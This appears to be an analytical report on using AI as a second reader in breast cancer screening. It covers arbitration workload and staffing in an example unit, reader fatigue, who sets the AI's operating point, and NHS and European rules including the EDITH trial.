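Randomisation made MASAI's two groups alike in age, risk and time since the last screen, apart from chance differences. The extra cancers detected in the AI group therefore came from the new way of reading, not from a delay like the one in Denmark or from radiologists' choice of software as in Germany. The control group also let researchers compare interval cancers, which was not possible in the Stockholm trial.

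Live programmes have other strengths. MASAI used one reading unit, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the AI. PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers, and the company updated the software ten times during the study. PRAIM also showed how radiologists behave when they are free to decide how to use a new tool.

MASAI randomised women to a package of changes. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the scores and marks they saw, the rule about who could read alone and the instruction to recall women at extra high risk. Each of these could change which cases went to a meeting and how the two radiologists decided. Even if both groups held the same number of meetings, they may have discussed different kinds of cases. The AI group's meetings might have caught or dismissed more cancers than the control group's, and the overall results would not show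 it.

To isolate the effect of arbitration, researchers would have to randomise the disputed cases, for example between arbitrators who see the AI's marks and arbitrators who do not. Even a trial as large as MASAI would have too few of these cases. At a consensus rate of 4%, about 2,100 cases in each group would go to a consensus meeting. In Norway, about 3 in every 1,000 dismissed cases were followed by an interval cancer. At that rate, each group would have only about six interval cancers among these cases, even if the arbitrators dismissed all of them.

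The German conferences dismissed suspicions about roughly 35,000 women. At the Norwegian rate, around 100 of these women would have interval cancers, enough to begin comparing the kinds of cases that arbitrators get wrong. PRAIM's follow-up could examine both warnings that one radiologist rejected and suspicions that a whole conference dismissed, although the way radiologists chose their software would still complicate any comparison between the two groups.

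## Staffing the arbitration step

In MASAI and the German programme, AI barely changed the number of consensus meetings, so neither needed many more people to attend them. A service that uses AI as the second reader would probably need many more people to arbitrate. All readers would have fewer routine mammograms to read, but only those permitted to arbitrate could take on the extra arbitration.

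### One unit's hours

This example uses a unit that screens 25,000 women a year and arbitrates only disagreements. As in the London study by Warren and colleagues, the AI cannot analyse the mammograms of 8.7% of the women, so it replaces one human reading for the other 22,825. Among these women, the arbitration rate rises from 3.9% to 9.4%, the rates at the London study's centre that arbitrates only disagreements. An ordinary reading takes 59 seconds, the average in the Aberdeen study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, and an arbitration takes five times as long, as Kelly and colleagues assumed.

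| Per year | Two human readers | First reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | 50,000 | 27,175 |
| Hours of ordinary reading | 819 | 445 |
| Arbitrations | 975 | 2,230 |
| Hours of arbitration | 80 | 183 |
| Total hours | 899 | 628 |

The unit saves about 374 hours of ordinary reading and adds about 103 hours of arbitration. The net saving of 271 hours is 30% of the total, but only about seven 37.5-hour weeks of one person's work. Readers also run assessment clinics and attend meetings, and replacing the second reading does not shorten either.

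The reading time is uncertain. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 69 seconds and a median of 36 in English screening. At 69 seconds, the unit would save 437 hours of reading and add 120 hours of arbitration. The ratio of time saved to time added is the same at any reading time, because the example expresses arbitration time as a number of readings.

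### Who gains the time and who loses it

CO-OPS, a randomised trial at 46 English centres between 2012 and 2014, gives the size of a typical reading team. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports 360 readers: 186 radiologists, 143 radiographers and 31 breast clinicians. Centres had an average of 7.8 readers, and the median centre screened 25,540 women in the trial year. The unit in the example would therefore have about eight readers, made up of four radiologists, three radiographers and one breast clinician.

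If the eight readers share ordinary reading equally, AI saves each of them 47 hours a year. The effect on each arbitrator's workload depends on how many arbitrators there are. In the next table, one person settles each case.

| Readers who arbitrate | Change in yearly hours, each arbitrator | Change in yearly hours, each other reader |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | −34 | – |
| Five | −26 | −47 |
| Three | −12 | −47 |
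| Two | +5 | −47 |
| One | +56 | −47 |

The unit saves 271 hours in every row. But with only one or two arbitrators, the most senior people work more than before and their colleagues work less. If two arbitrators discuss every case, and each discussion takes as long as five readings, each arbitrator works 56 extra hours, the same as one arbitrator working alone.

Arbitrations rise 2.4-fold among the women whose mammograms the AI can read, just under the 2.5-fold limit that Kelly and colleagues set for their London test. A limit that seems acceptable for the service can therefore still allow more arbitrations than the one or two people who settle them can handle.

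Shorter arbitrations would change the result. In Aberdeen, ordinary readings average 30 to 60 seconds and arbitrations 60 to 120 seconds, so an arbitration takes about two times as long as a reading rather than five. At that ratio, the unit would add only 41 hours of arbitration, and even a single arbitrator would end the year with about six hours less work.

The unit could also give its arbitrators fewer ordinary mammograms to read. If it has two arbitrators, moving about 290 readings a year from each to their colleagues would cancel the increase. However, arbitrators in England are supposed to read a minimum number of mammograms, and AI already makes that minimum harder to reach.

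### The available readers

England dealt with an earlier shortage of readers by moving routine reading away from radiologists. PHE Screening's *Workforce survey highlights strain on breast screening service* (2016) describes the growth in demand in the early 2000s, when the programme began to invite women up to the age of 70 and to take two views at every screen. Radiographers then trained as advanced practitioners and took over work such as reading mammograms. Only doctors arbitrated until 2016. Using AI as the second reader similarly reduces routine reading work and leaves arbitration to a smaller group.

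By the time of CO-OPS, 143 of the readers (40%) were radiographers. It is unclear how many of them could arbitrate alone under today's English rules, which allow consultant radiographers to do so but not advanced practitioners. The 2016 paper describes all 143 as advanced practitioners, while the 2024 paper says the group included consultants. If all three radiographers in the example unit were advanced practitioners, at most five people there could arbitrate alone.

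The CO-OPS figures are more than ten years old. EEPRU's *Theme 4*, a project description from a health economics research unit at the University of Sheffield, reports that radiographers now read mammograms in most English services. It cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that found no significant difference between radiologists and radiographers as first readers in cancers detected, recalls or positive predictive value. It also cites older research by Bennett and colleagues suggesting that pairs of radiographers might recall more women.

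EEPRU plans to model the staffing and costs of having radiographers do more of the reading, possibly alongside AI. If radiographers usually read first and AI second, radiologists would hardly be needed for routine reading but would still have to arbitrate many cases. Even if first readers recalled only slightly more women, the arbitrators would then have more work, unless the AI flagged the same women.

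The Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortfall of consultants at 22% in London and 43% in the North East of England, and at 30% in teaching hospitals and 43% in small acute hospitals. These figures cover all radiologists, so they may not match the shortage in breast screening. They still suggest that results from London may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because services in other regions may have fewer people to take on the extra cases. Recruitment freezes, which affected 38% of UK radiology departments in 2025, would make it harder to add an arbitrator.

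The obvious alternative is overtime, which radiologists already relied on ten years ago. PHE Screening's *Our breast screening workforce survey results underline scale of challenge* (2016) reports that radiologists were doing a significant share of their clinical work outside their contracts. The 2015 census it draws on also found that a third of radiologists were due to retire within ten years.

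In the Swedish and Danish programmes, all the readers were radiologists. MASAI in Sweden had sixteen, and the Copenhagen region had nineteen senior radiologists for single reading. Where every reader is a radiologist, profession does not limit who can arbitrate, though seniority still may. If all sixteen MASAI radiologists could attend consensus meetings, the unit was closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

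### Fitting arbitration into the week

The example unit would arbitrate about 43 cases a week instead of 19. A weekly session of an hour and a half would grow to three and a half hours, or the unit would need more sessions.

The AI would not cause a delay. In Kelly and colleagues' London test, it finished reading a median of 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came after about two days. Any disagreement would therefore be known as soon as the first reader finished. After that, the woman's wait would depend on how soon an arbitrator was free.

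The number of cases would also vary from week to week. In CO-OPS, human readers disagreed on about 6% of women attending for the first time and fewer than 3% of those who had attended before. The difference between these groups could be smaller with AI, since the Google system recalled fewer first-time attenders than human readers did. A service would have to measure this locally before setting the length of its sessions.

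Aberdeen drew its panels for the AI's extra flags from a pool of five senior readers with at least five years' experience. Each reader in a pool of five sees 40% of the cases on average if panels have two members, and 60% if they have three. If the example unit sent every disagreement to such a panel, each senior reader would see about 890 cases a year with panels of two and about 1,340 with panels of three.

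Some of the extra work would be clerical. Kelly and colleagues studied the workflow at two NHS services and interviewed seven radiologists from other services. Eight of the nine services used paper to show which reading step came next, and staff valued the paper as a safeguard against sending women the wrong result. An AI cannot fill in a paper form, and at the time of the study the NHS screening software could not record the AI's result automatically.

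The software also required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not provide. Arbitrators might end up entering the reasons, but Kelly and colleagues do not estimate how long this would take.

### Fatigue and the order of reading

Longer arbitration sessions could tire arbitrators and change their decisions, but most of the screening research on fatigue concerns routine reading. CO-OPS was based on the idea that readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch. If both readers follow the same order, they are tired when they reach the same women, so the researchers had the two readers go through some batches in opposite orders. At least one of them would then be fresh for each woman.

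The trial randomised batches covering about 1.2 million women. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers read a batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read it in the same order. Readers disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of women respectively, so the order made little difference to how many cases reached arbitration. The trial did not vary the order or length of arbitration sessions.

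First readers' performance also did not decline as expected. Over a batch of 40 women, the share they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the share of cancers they detected stayed the same.

In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same trial to examine sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. First readers' recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, with no measurable loss of sensitivity. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. After a night or another long break, the recall rate started at about 5%.

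Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers start to require stronger evidence before they recall a woman, but do not become worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. In England this stricter threshold seems to have removed mainly false alarms. In a Norwegian study that they summarise, of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, over the first 100 cases false positives fell by 19%, but detected cancers also fell by 5%. The study could not rule out that radiologists had saved difficult cases for later.

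Readers seem to recall more women at the start of a session. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) covered seven readers at one English centre and more than 170,000 cases. The readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten.

If arbitrators behave the same way, someone who settles a few cases between other tasks would send a larger share of women to the clinic than someone who works through a long list. The London pairs worked in batches of ten, so they may have made most of their decisions at the more cautious start of a session. This is conjecture, because the 2024 analysis used only first readers' decisions. Its advice to allow uninterrupted sessions of up to 200 women does not extend to arbitration.

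Arbitration might also be more tiring than routine reading, because every case is in doubt. *Fatigue in radiology* describes two studies of general radiology, where difficult images are more common than in screening. In one, ten trainees working shifts of more than ten hours made major errors in 2% of their reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. In the other, which covered 2.9 million examinations, major errors increased with longer shifts and heavier workloads. Neither study involved screening mammograms, and an arbitration session of three and a half hours is much shorter than the trainees' shifts.

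Tomosynthesis could add to the strain because each examination contains many images. In the *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, Searjeant and colleagues tracked readers' eyes over 40 tomosynthesis cases. The average blink lengthened from 143 milliseconds at the 20th case to 228 at the 40th, which they interpret as a sign of fatigue. They do not report in the abstract whether the readers made more mistakes.

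### How common cancer is among the cases

Readers also respond to how often they see cancer. Half of the 758 women in the Swedish reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer. The study is one of the few to include the consensus step, in which two of the three study radiologists discussed every case that either reader had flagged. The table compares their decisions with those made for the same women in ordinary screening years earlier. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

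| | Ordinary screening | Study without AI | Study with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 258 | 444 | 352 |
| Recalled after discussion | 238 | 431 | 337 |
| Flagged women with cancer, not recalled | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Flagged women without cancer, not recalled | 11 | 2 | 4 |

In ordinary screening, consensus discussions dismissed 11 of 17 false alarms. In the study, they dismissed only 2 of 126 without AI and 4 of 57 with it. Most of the women dismissed in the study, counting all dismissals, had cancer.

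Prevalence may not be the only reason, since the study radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare and each discussion included at least one person who had already read the case.

Using AI as the second reader would probably have the opposite effect on arbitrators. In Larsen and colleagues' simulation, a more sensitive AI setting sent additional cases to the meetings, and fewer than 1% of these were screen-detected or interval cancers. Arbitrators who seldom see a flag turn out to be cancer might dismiss flags more readily, including correct ones. No study described here tested this by giving arbitrators the same cases in groups with different proportions of cancer.

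The Swedish study also compared how often readers withdrew a suspicion after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist who did all the second readings withdrew 102 of 251 suspicions (41%), and the two who shared the first readings withdrew 66 of 321 (21%). The comparison can't show whether experienced readers are harder to sway, because the paper is inconsistent about the second reader's experience. That reader is the least experienced of the three in the methods section but more experienced in a note to the results. These withdrawals also happened during ordinary reading, before the consensus discussion.

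### Whether enough readers would still qualify

Under the English criteria, an arbitrator should read more than 5,000 cases a year, including 4,000 screening mammograms. The eight readers in the example unit average 6,250 screening readings each when two people read each woman's mammograms, and about 3,400 when AI is the second reader. With AI, none of them would meet the 4,000 minimum if they shared the work equally.

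The unit has enough readings for at most six people to reach 4,000. It could give more mammograms to the likely arbitrators, but if five of them read 4,000 each, the other three readers would have about 2,400 each and little chance of qualifying as arbitrators later. Giving arbitrators fewer ordinary mammograms to make room for disputed cases would make the problem worse.

Small services would have even less flexibility. The smallest centre in CO-OPS screened 8,152 women. With AI as second reader and the same share of unreadable mammograms, it would have about 8,900 readings a year, enough for two people to reach 4,000 each. When one of them was the first reader, the other would have to arbitrate, leaving nobody to cover illness or holidays. Neighbouring services could share arbitrators, but they would have to organise access to the images and earlier mammograms.

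Many readers may have fallen short of the minimum even without AI. CO-OPS readers were supposed to read at least 5,000 cases a year. The median in the trial was 5,640, but a quarter read fewer than 2,600. Some of them may have joined partway through the year or also worked elsewhere. MASAI also included four radiologists who read 3,000 examinations a year or fewer, though the trial's overall results do not show how well those four performed.

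Programmes could lower the minimum or count arbitrated cases towards it. In the example unit, if two readers did all the arbitration, counting those cases would raise each one's total from about 3,400 to 4,500, but if all eight shared it, each would still have only about 3,700. Counting arbitrated cases would therefore favour giving arbitration to a few people. It is not known whether 4,000 ordinary readings are still the right preparation for arbitrating between a person and an AI.

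Trainees also need cases, because a new consultant radiologist in England can arbitrate only after reading more than 5,000 in training. Five thousand cases is 10% of the example unit's readings with two human readers, and 18% with AI. The cases would still be available, but the trainee would leave fewer for the qualified readers, who are already short of readings.

Supervising trainees would also take staff time. If a trainee reads first and the AI second, no qualified person sees the mammograms that both judge normal. A service that considers this unsafe would need a qualified reader to check the trainee's cases. Checking 5,000 cases would take about 82 hours, or 22% of the ordinary reading time that AI saves. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, 83% of clinical directors were already concerned that staff shortages were harming training.

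Old mammograms with known outcomes could provide extra practice. At the detection rate in CO-OPS, 5,000 ordinary screens contain about 44 detected cancers, and a teaching set could include many more. But the Swedish study suggests that people who practise on sets with a high proportion of cancers may become too willing to recall women. A better set for future arbitrators might contain disputed cases in realistic proportions, including AI flags that proved wrong.

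Trainees could also sit in on arbitration panels, which would have more than twice as many cases to learn from. Readers at Bradford recalled fewer women after reviewing cases they had flagged but colleagues had judged normal, so seeing disputed cases may help. It is not known whether AI's false alarms teach as much as a colleague's.

### What readers want from an AI

Outside the London arbitration study, there is little evidence on readers' views. The Aberdeen researchers say that the preferences of readers and of women attending screening guided their design, in which AI supports human decisions rather than replacing them. This does not show that readers would accept the same system in place of a colleague.

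Kelly and colleagues conducted interviews about practical obstacles to using AI as the second reader. They suggest that an AI with more false alarms might lose its users' trust, but they did not measure trust.

The interviews do not show how readers would feel about the change in their jobs. Some might welcome fewer routine mammograms and more time in clinics. Others might find arbitration more stressful, or leave if it filled most of their reading time. Losing even one arbitrator would badly affect a service that has only two.

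## Which decisions each design leaves to people

A service depends more on its arbitrators under some designs than others, because each design gives the AI a different role in the decision. The four powers that matter are flagging a case as suspicious, closing it as normal, overruling a flag, and setting the operating point.

| Power | Human double reading | AI as second reader | AI triage | AI as additional reader |
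|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a case | Either reader | First reader or AI | Anyone who reads it | Either reader, then the AI |
| Close it as normal | Both readers if they agree, otherwise arbitrators | First reader and AI if they agree, otherwise arbitrators | One reader if the score is low, two if it is high; arbitrators if a reader flags it | Two readers or arbitrators, unless the AI flags it; then a further review |
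| Overrule a flag | Arbitrators | Arbitrators | Arbitrators | Arbitrators or the further reviewers |
| Set the operating point | Nobody; each reader has a personal threshold | Whoever configures the AI | Whoever configures the AI, which fixes how many women have two readers | Whoever configures the AI, which fixes how many further reviews there are |

In these designs, only people can overrule a flag, and the AI can never close a case alone. When the AI is the second reader, however, one person and the AI can close a case together. They did so for 19,458 of 22,583 women (86%) at the London centre studied by Warren and colleagues, where every recall went to arbitration. If only disagreements go to arbitration, they can also send a woman to the clinic.

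A programme can let AI help clear mammograms as normal while leaving recall decisions to people. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study from Aberdeen, simulated two arrangements. In the first, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader. At the strictest operating point, this saved 44% of readings and reduced recalls by 5.8%, but missed one cancer that routine reading had found. In the second, the AI replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both judged the mammogram normal, so no woman was recalled without a second person's opinion. At a more sensitive operating point, this saved 37% of readings, reduced recalls by 12.2% and missed none of the cancers found by routine reading. The different operating points make the comparison imperfect, but requiring a second person's opinion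 before recall seems to give up only a modest part of the saving in readings.

### False alarms get a second look, but shared misses do not

Suppose that Anne, who has harmless calcium deposits, attends a screening service that uses AI as the second reader. The first reader judges her mammogram normal, but the AI draws a box around the deposits. An arbitrator compares the images with those from three years ago, finds no change and returns her to routine screening.

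Ruth has a small cancer, partly hidden by dense tissue. The first reader misses it, and the AI's score is just below the threshold, so the AI doesn't mark the area. She receives a normal result, and nobody looks at her mammogram again unless she develops symptoms or comes back for her next screen in three years.

The arbitrator could correct the AI's mistake about Anne but never saw Ruth's case. When AI is the second reader, the first reader is the only person who can flag a cancer that the AI misses.

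The London study shows how often each kind of loss occurs. The table accounts for all 723 women with cancer, with counts calculated from Warren and colleagues' percentages.

| | Two human readers | First reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 347 | 356 |
| Flagged, then dismissed at arbitration | 56 | 117 |
| Judged normal by both readers | 320 | 250 |

The pairs overruled the AI on 93 of the 117 dismissed cancers; only the first reader had flagged the other 24. Another 250 women with cancer had scans that never went to an arbitrator, so better arbitration could not have helped them.

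The AI arm had fewer such cases than the human arm, so two human readers are not necessarily safer. Most of the 250 cancers may have been impossible to see, since 247 were interval or next-round cancers. The other three are the clearest losses because the screening programme originally found them with the help of a second human reader.

Among 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues counted 40 cancers that were caught by two human readers but missed when the AI replaced the second reader. The count probably includes some cancers that a second reader had flagged but nobody diagnosed until later, either between screening rounds or at the next round. At that rate, the 25,000-woman unit in the staffing example would have eight or nine such cases a year.

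A service has good reason to choose its first readers as carefully as its arbitrators. English rules set stricter requirements for arbitrators than for first readers, which makes sense when a second person also reads every mammogram. First readers may also change how they work once an AI replaces that person. Some might read less carefully because the AI will check the case, and others might read more carefully because no other person will.

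### Who sets the operating point

A slightly lower operating point would have sent Ruth to an arbitrator, but also many more women like Anne. In the London feasibility test, the AI at first recalled more than twice as many women as the first readers did. After about two weeks, the research team, which included staff from Google and the NHS, changed the thresholds.

The team had no cancer outcomes at that point, so it used recall rates from the first 3,678 women. These showed that the AI was flagging too many cases, but not how many cancers a higher threshold would miss. Even the whole test of 9,266 women included only 73 screen-detected cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The example unit would need five to eight months to collect that many from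 women whose mammograms the AI can read. It would have to wait up to three years to include interval cancers.

A service can see within weeks how a new threshold affects its arbitrators' workload, but has to wait much longer to learn its effect on cancers. That makes it tempting to set the threshold mainly by workload. In London, differences in the women screened may also explain part of the change in recall rates, as rates varied considerably from week to week and the later period had a higher proportion of women with cancer.

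The two services' adjusted rates were 6.7% and 10%. In the example unit, an AI with the higher rate would flag about 750 more women a year than one with the lower rate. If the first reader flagged none of those women, the extra arbitrations would take about 62 hours, assuming each takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. This is more than half of the 103 hours that AI as second reader adds to arbitration in the original example.

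Warren and colleagues expect the staff of a screening centre to agree the operating point before live use. The developer would first propose one based on local mammograms, as Google did with 10,000 cases from each London centre. Staff can make a real choice only if the developer shows them how many arbitrations and missed cancers to expect at several operating points. Arbitrators should probably take part in the decision but not make it alone, since they have an interest in fewer flags.

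A service may have the authority to change the AI's setting but be unable to do so in practice. In Aberdeen, the developer offered four fixed operating points and recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from older local data. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study.

Kelly and colleagues support "predetermined change control plans", under which regulators approve certain kinds of adjustment in advance. Such a plan could also name the person who may change the threshold, the data that person needs and the number of arbitrations that should trigger a review. But adjusting the threshold can compensate only for moderate changes, so the developer may have to retrain the AI after a major change in imaging.

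### Proposals to change who decides

Warren and colleagues suggest that programmes could recall women without arbitration when the AI gives them a very high score. This would stop arbitrators from dismissing the AI's strongest flags. The main objection is that radiologists see no reason to recall many women, even among those with the highest scores.

In the MASAI trial's 2023 analysis, the AI labelled 490 women extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them and found cancer in 136. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added the other 301, increasing total recalls in the AI group by 35%. At least 28% of the 490 had cancer, about the same as the share among all women recalled in that group, so the average yield would have looked acceptable. But automatic recall would have changed the outcome only for the 301, and nobody knows how many of them had cancer.

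Direct recall may also catch few of the cancers missed at arbitration. In London, most of these were interval and next-round cancers, and direct recall would help only if the AI gave many of them very high scores.

Showing arbitrators the AI's confidence and reasons would give them more information while leaving the decision to them. However, Kelly and colleagues warn that their AI's scores are not calibrated well enough to be read as probabilities of disease. An arbitrator who took a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of cancer could be badly misled. Arbitrators also may not follow the scores they are shown. Those in Stockholm could see the scores and still recalled fewer than 5% of women flagged only by the AI.

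Warren and colleagues also suggest letting the AI analyse earlier mammograms. This might make more difference, because in Aberdeen more than half of the dismissals followed a comparison with earlier images that the AI had not seen. If the AI could make the same comparison, it might raise fewer of these flags.

With feedback and audit, arbitrators could still overrule the AI, but the service would check how they used that power. At the London rates, arbitrators at the example unit would overrule the AI on about 47 women with cancer each year. The AI would have marked the cancer in only about 27 of these cases, or five or six for each of five arbitrators working alone. Most of the diagnoses would come up to three years later. These numbers would be too small for a service to tell whether one arbitrator was worse than another, but it could combine cases with neighbouring services to look for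 common mistakes.

An audit that reviewed only the missed cancers would also push arbitrators towards recalling too many women. In London, the pairs correctly dismissed the AI's flag in about 25 women without cancer for each cancer they dismissed. Reviewers should see both kinds of case, without knowing the outcomes.

None of these proposals would help Ruth. To help her, a service would need a second person to read some of the mammograms that both the first reader and the AI had judged normal. The example unit would have roughly 20,000 of these a year. Reading a random 5% of them would take about 16 hours a year and, based on Kelly and colleagues' 40 missed cancers, would find only about one cancer every two and a half years.

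Choosing the mammograms with AI scores just below the operating point should find more cancers. It would work much like lowering the operating point, but an ordinary second reader would see the cases first, so fewer would reach arbitration. The objection is that the choice of which AI misses to recheck would depend on the AI's own scores. It would not find cancers with very low scores, for which an independent human reader is most valuable.

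### What the NHS allows

The NHS programme requires two human readers, so a service cannot simply replace one with AI. Under the *Breast screening pathway requirements*, readers who meet the radiology quality standards must double-read every examination, and the reader directly responsible for a result must record it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that using AI as the second reader would require changes to the national guidelines and the software.

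The UK National Screening Committee makes recommendations on screening programmes, and its *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) classes adding AI as a major modification. The committee must first review the evidence rigorously, and any recommendation to change the programme goes to public consultation.

Later that year, the evidence did not persuade the UK National Screening Committee. Its *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) reports that no AI had matched two expert readers in studies using test cases. The committee's other reasons included one that bears directly on arbitration, which was that nobody knew how readers would behave when working with AI. According to *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, this was because no prospective study had compared a complete AI pathway with current practice.

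In May 2023, the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation. It still considered the evidence too weak to justify using AI in the NHS programme, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. The same article reports that, in an evaluation at a screening unit in Derby, an AI recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did. The London arbitration study has since provided evidence on readers' behaviour, though not from live screening.

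### How the EDITH trial divides the decisions

EDITH will test these decisions in live screening. NHS England announced in November 2026 that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. Each site will run ordinary double reading, AI as second reader and AI triage, according to the trial's ISRCTN registration. A computer will randomise whole clinic days, so all women screened at a clinic on the same day will be in the same group. It will also assign one of the approved AI systems to each site.

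In the triage arm, a very high AI score always sends the case to arbitration, even if both readers consider the mammogram normal. The AI can therefore trigger another human opinion but, unlike in direct recall, cannot recall a woman. In MASAI, two radiologists could close such a case on their own.

EDITH's main outcomes will be cancer detection and recall rates. Its researchers consider at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women meaningful, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. In London, the arm with AI as second reader found 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 than the human arm after arbitration. If EDITH's arbitrators treat the AI's flags the same way, its second-reader arm is likely to fall well short of one extra cancer per 1,000, however many cancers the AI flags.

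The researchers will also record the arbitration rate, the workload and how readers' behaviour varies with experience, time on task and the AI's threshold. These results could help services plan their staffing. Recruitment should end in November 2028. The first analysis will not include interval cancers, and if the schedule holds, the last women recruited will not complete three years of follow-up until late 2031.

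The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises that at least two human experts will make the "final decisions about cancer detection". This can hold for recalls if another person confirms each one, but not for every normal result, because in both AI arms many mammograms will have only one human reader. The sheet says that at least one expert will read each mammogram, but a woman could easily take the promise to mean that two people will check hers.

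During a short set-up phase at each site, two people will read every mammogram and may also consider the AI's result. The phase is partly meant to familiarise readers with the AI. It gives arbitrators some experience before the AI replaces one of the two readers, but it is too short for them to learn which of the cases they dismissed were later found to be cancer.

### Rules elsewhere in Europe

The latest European guidelines favour adding AI to human double reading over replacing a reader with it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* describes two new, non-binding Italian recommendations that adopt this advice. One suggests using AI after two people have read the mammogram, to find more lesions, and the other advises against replacing the second reader with AI.

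This advice keeps two people responsible for every normal result, so a cancer like Ruth's would have an extra chance of being found. But it does not relieve the shortage of readers, and it creates more work for arbitrators, as it did in Aberdeen. Neither recommendation covers triage, the design that MASAI tested.

Christiane Kuhl, director of radiology at Aachen University Hospital, told AuntMinnieEurope in *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe* that Germany's national programme neither encourages using AI for interpretation nor accepts it in place of a radiologist's reading. The PRAIM study stayed within this limit because two radiologists still read every mammogram.

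In the Danish Capital Region and the MASAI trial in Sweden, one radiologist's reading was enough for a low-risk mammogram, whereas the NHS requires two. Danish national guidelines did not allow a programme to leave out both radiologists.

### What women have said about it

Women attending screening have had some influence on these designs. Their preferences helped guide the Aberdeen study, although its main design would let one reader and the AI close a case together. In EDITH, patient and public representatives helped set the limit of two extra recalls per 1,000 women, which affects how cautious arbitrators can be.

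Few women have refused to take part in studies of AI screening. In Aberdeen, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out, and 43 did so in the London feasibility test. Neither figure shows much about women's views on replacing a reader, because the London AI could not affect anyone's care and the Aberdeen one could only prompt an extra review. MASAI's refusal rate of 0.2% is more informative, since women who took part might have only one human reader. But low refusal rates don't show who women think should decide, and they can result from women not reading the information or finding it inconvenient to opt out.

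EDITH includes interviews about why women opt out and what they think of AI. The information sheet may influence their answers. It says that in the second-reader arm, AI looks for cancers the expert might have missed, whereas the registration describes this arm as "replacing the second reader with AI". A woman who reads only the sheet may think the AI is an additional safeguard. To find out what she would accept, researchers would need to tell her plainly that if one expert and the AI both classify her mammogram as normal, no other person will look at it.

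Women who opt out of EDITH before their mammograms are taken will have two human readers. A programme that later adopted AI as the second reader could keep this choice. If 0.5% of women opted out, the example unit would need 125 more human second readings a year, which would take about two hours. The unit would already need a second person to read the mammograms of about 2,175 women whose images the AI cannot analyse.
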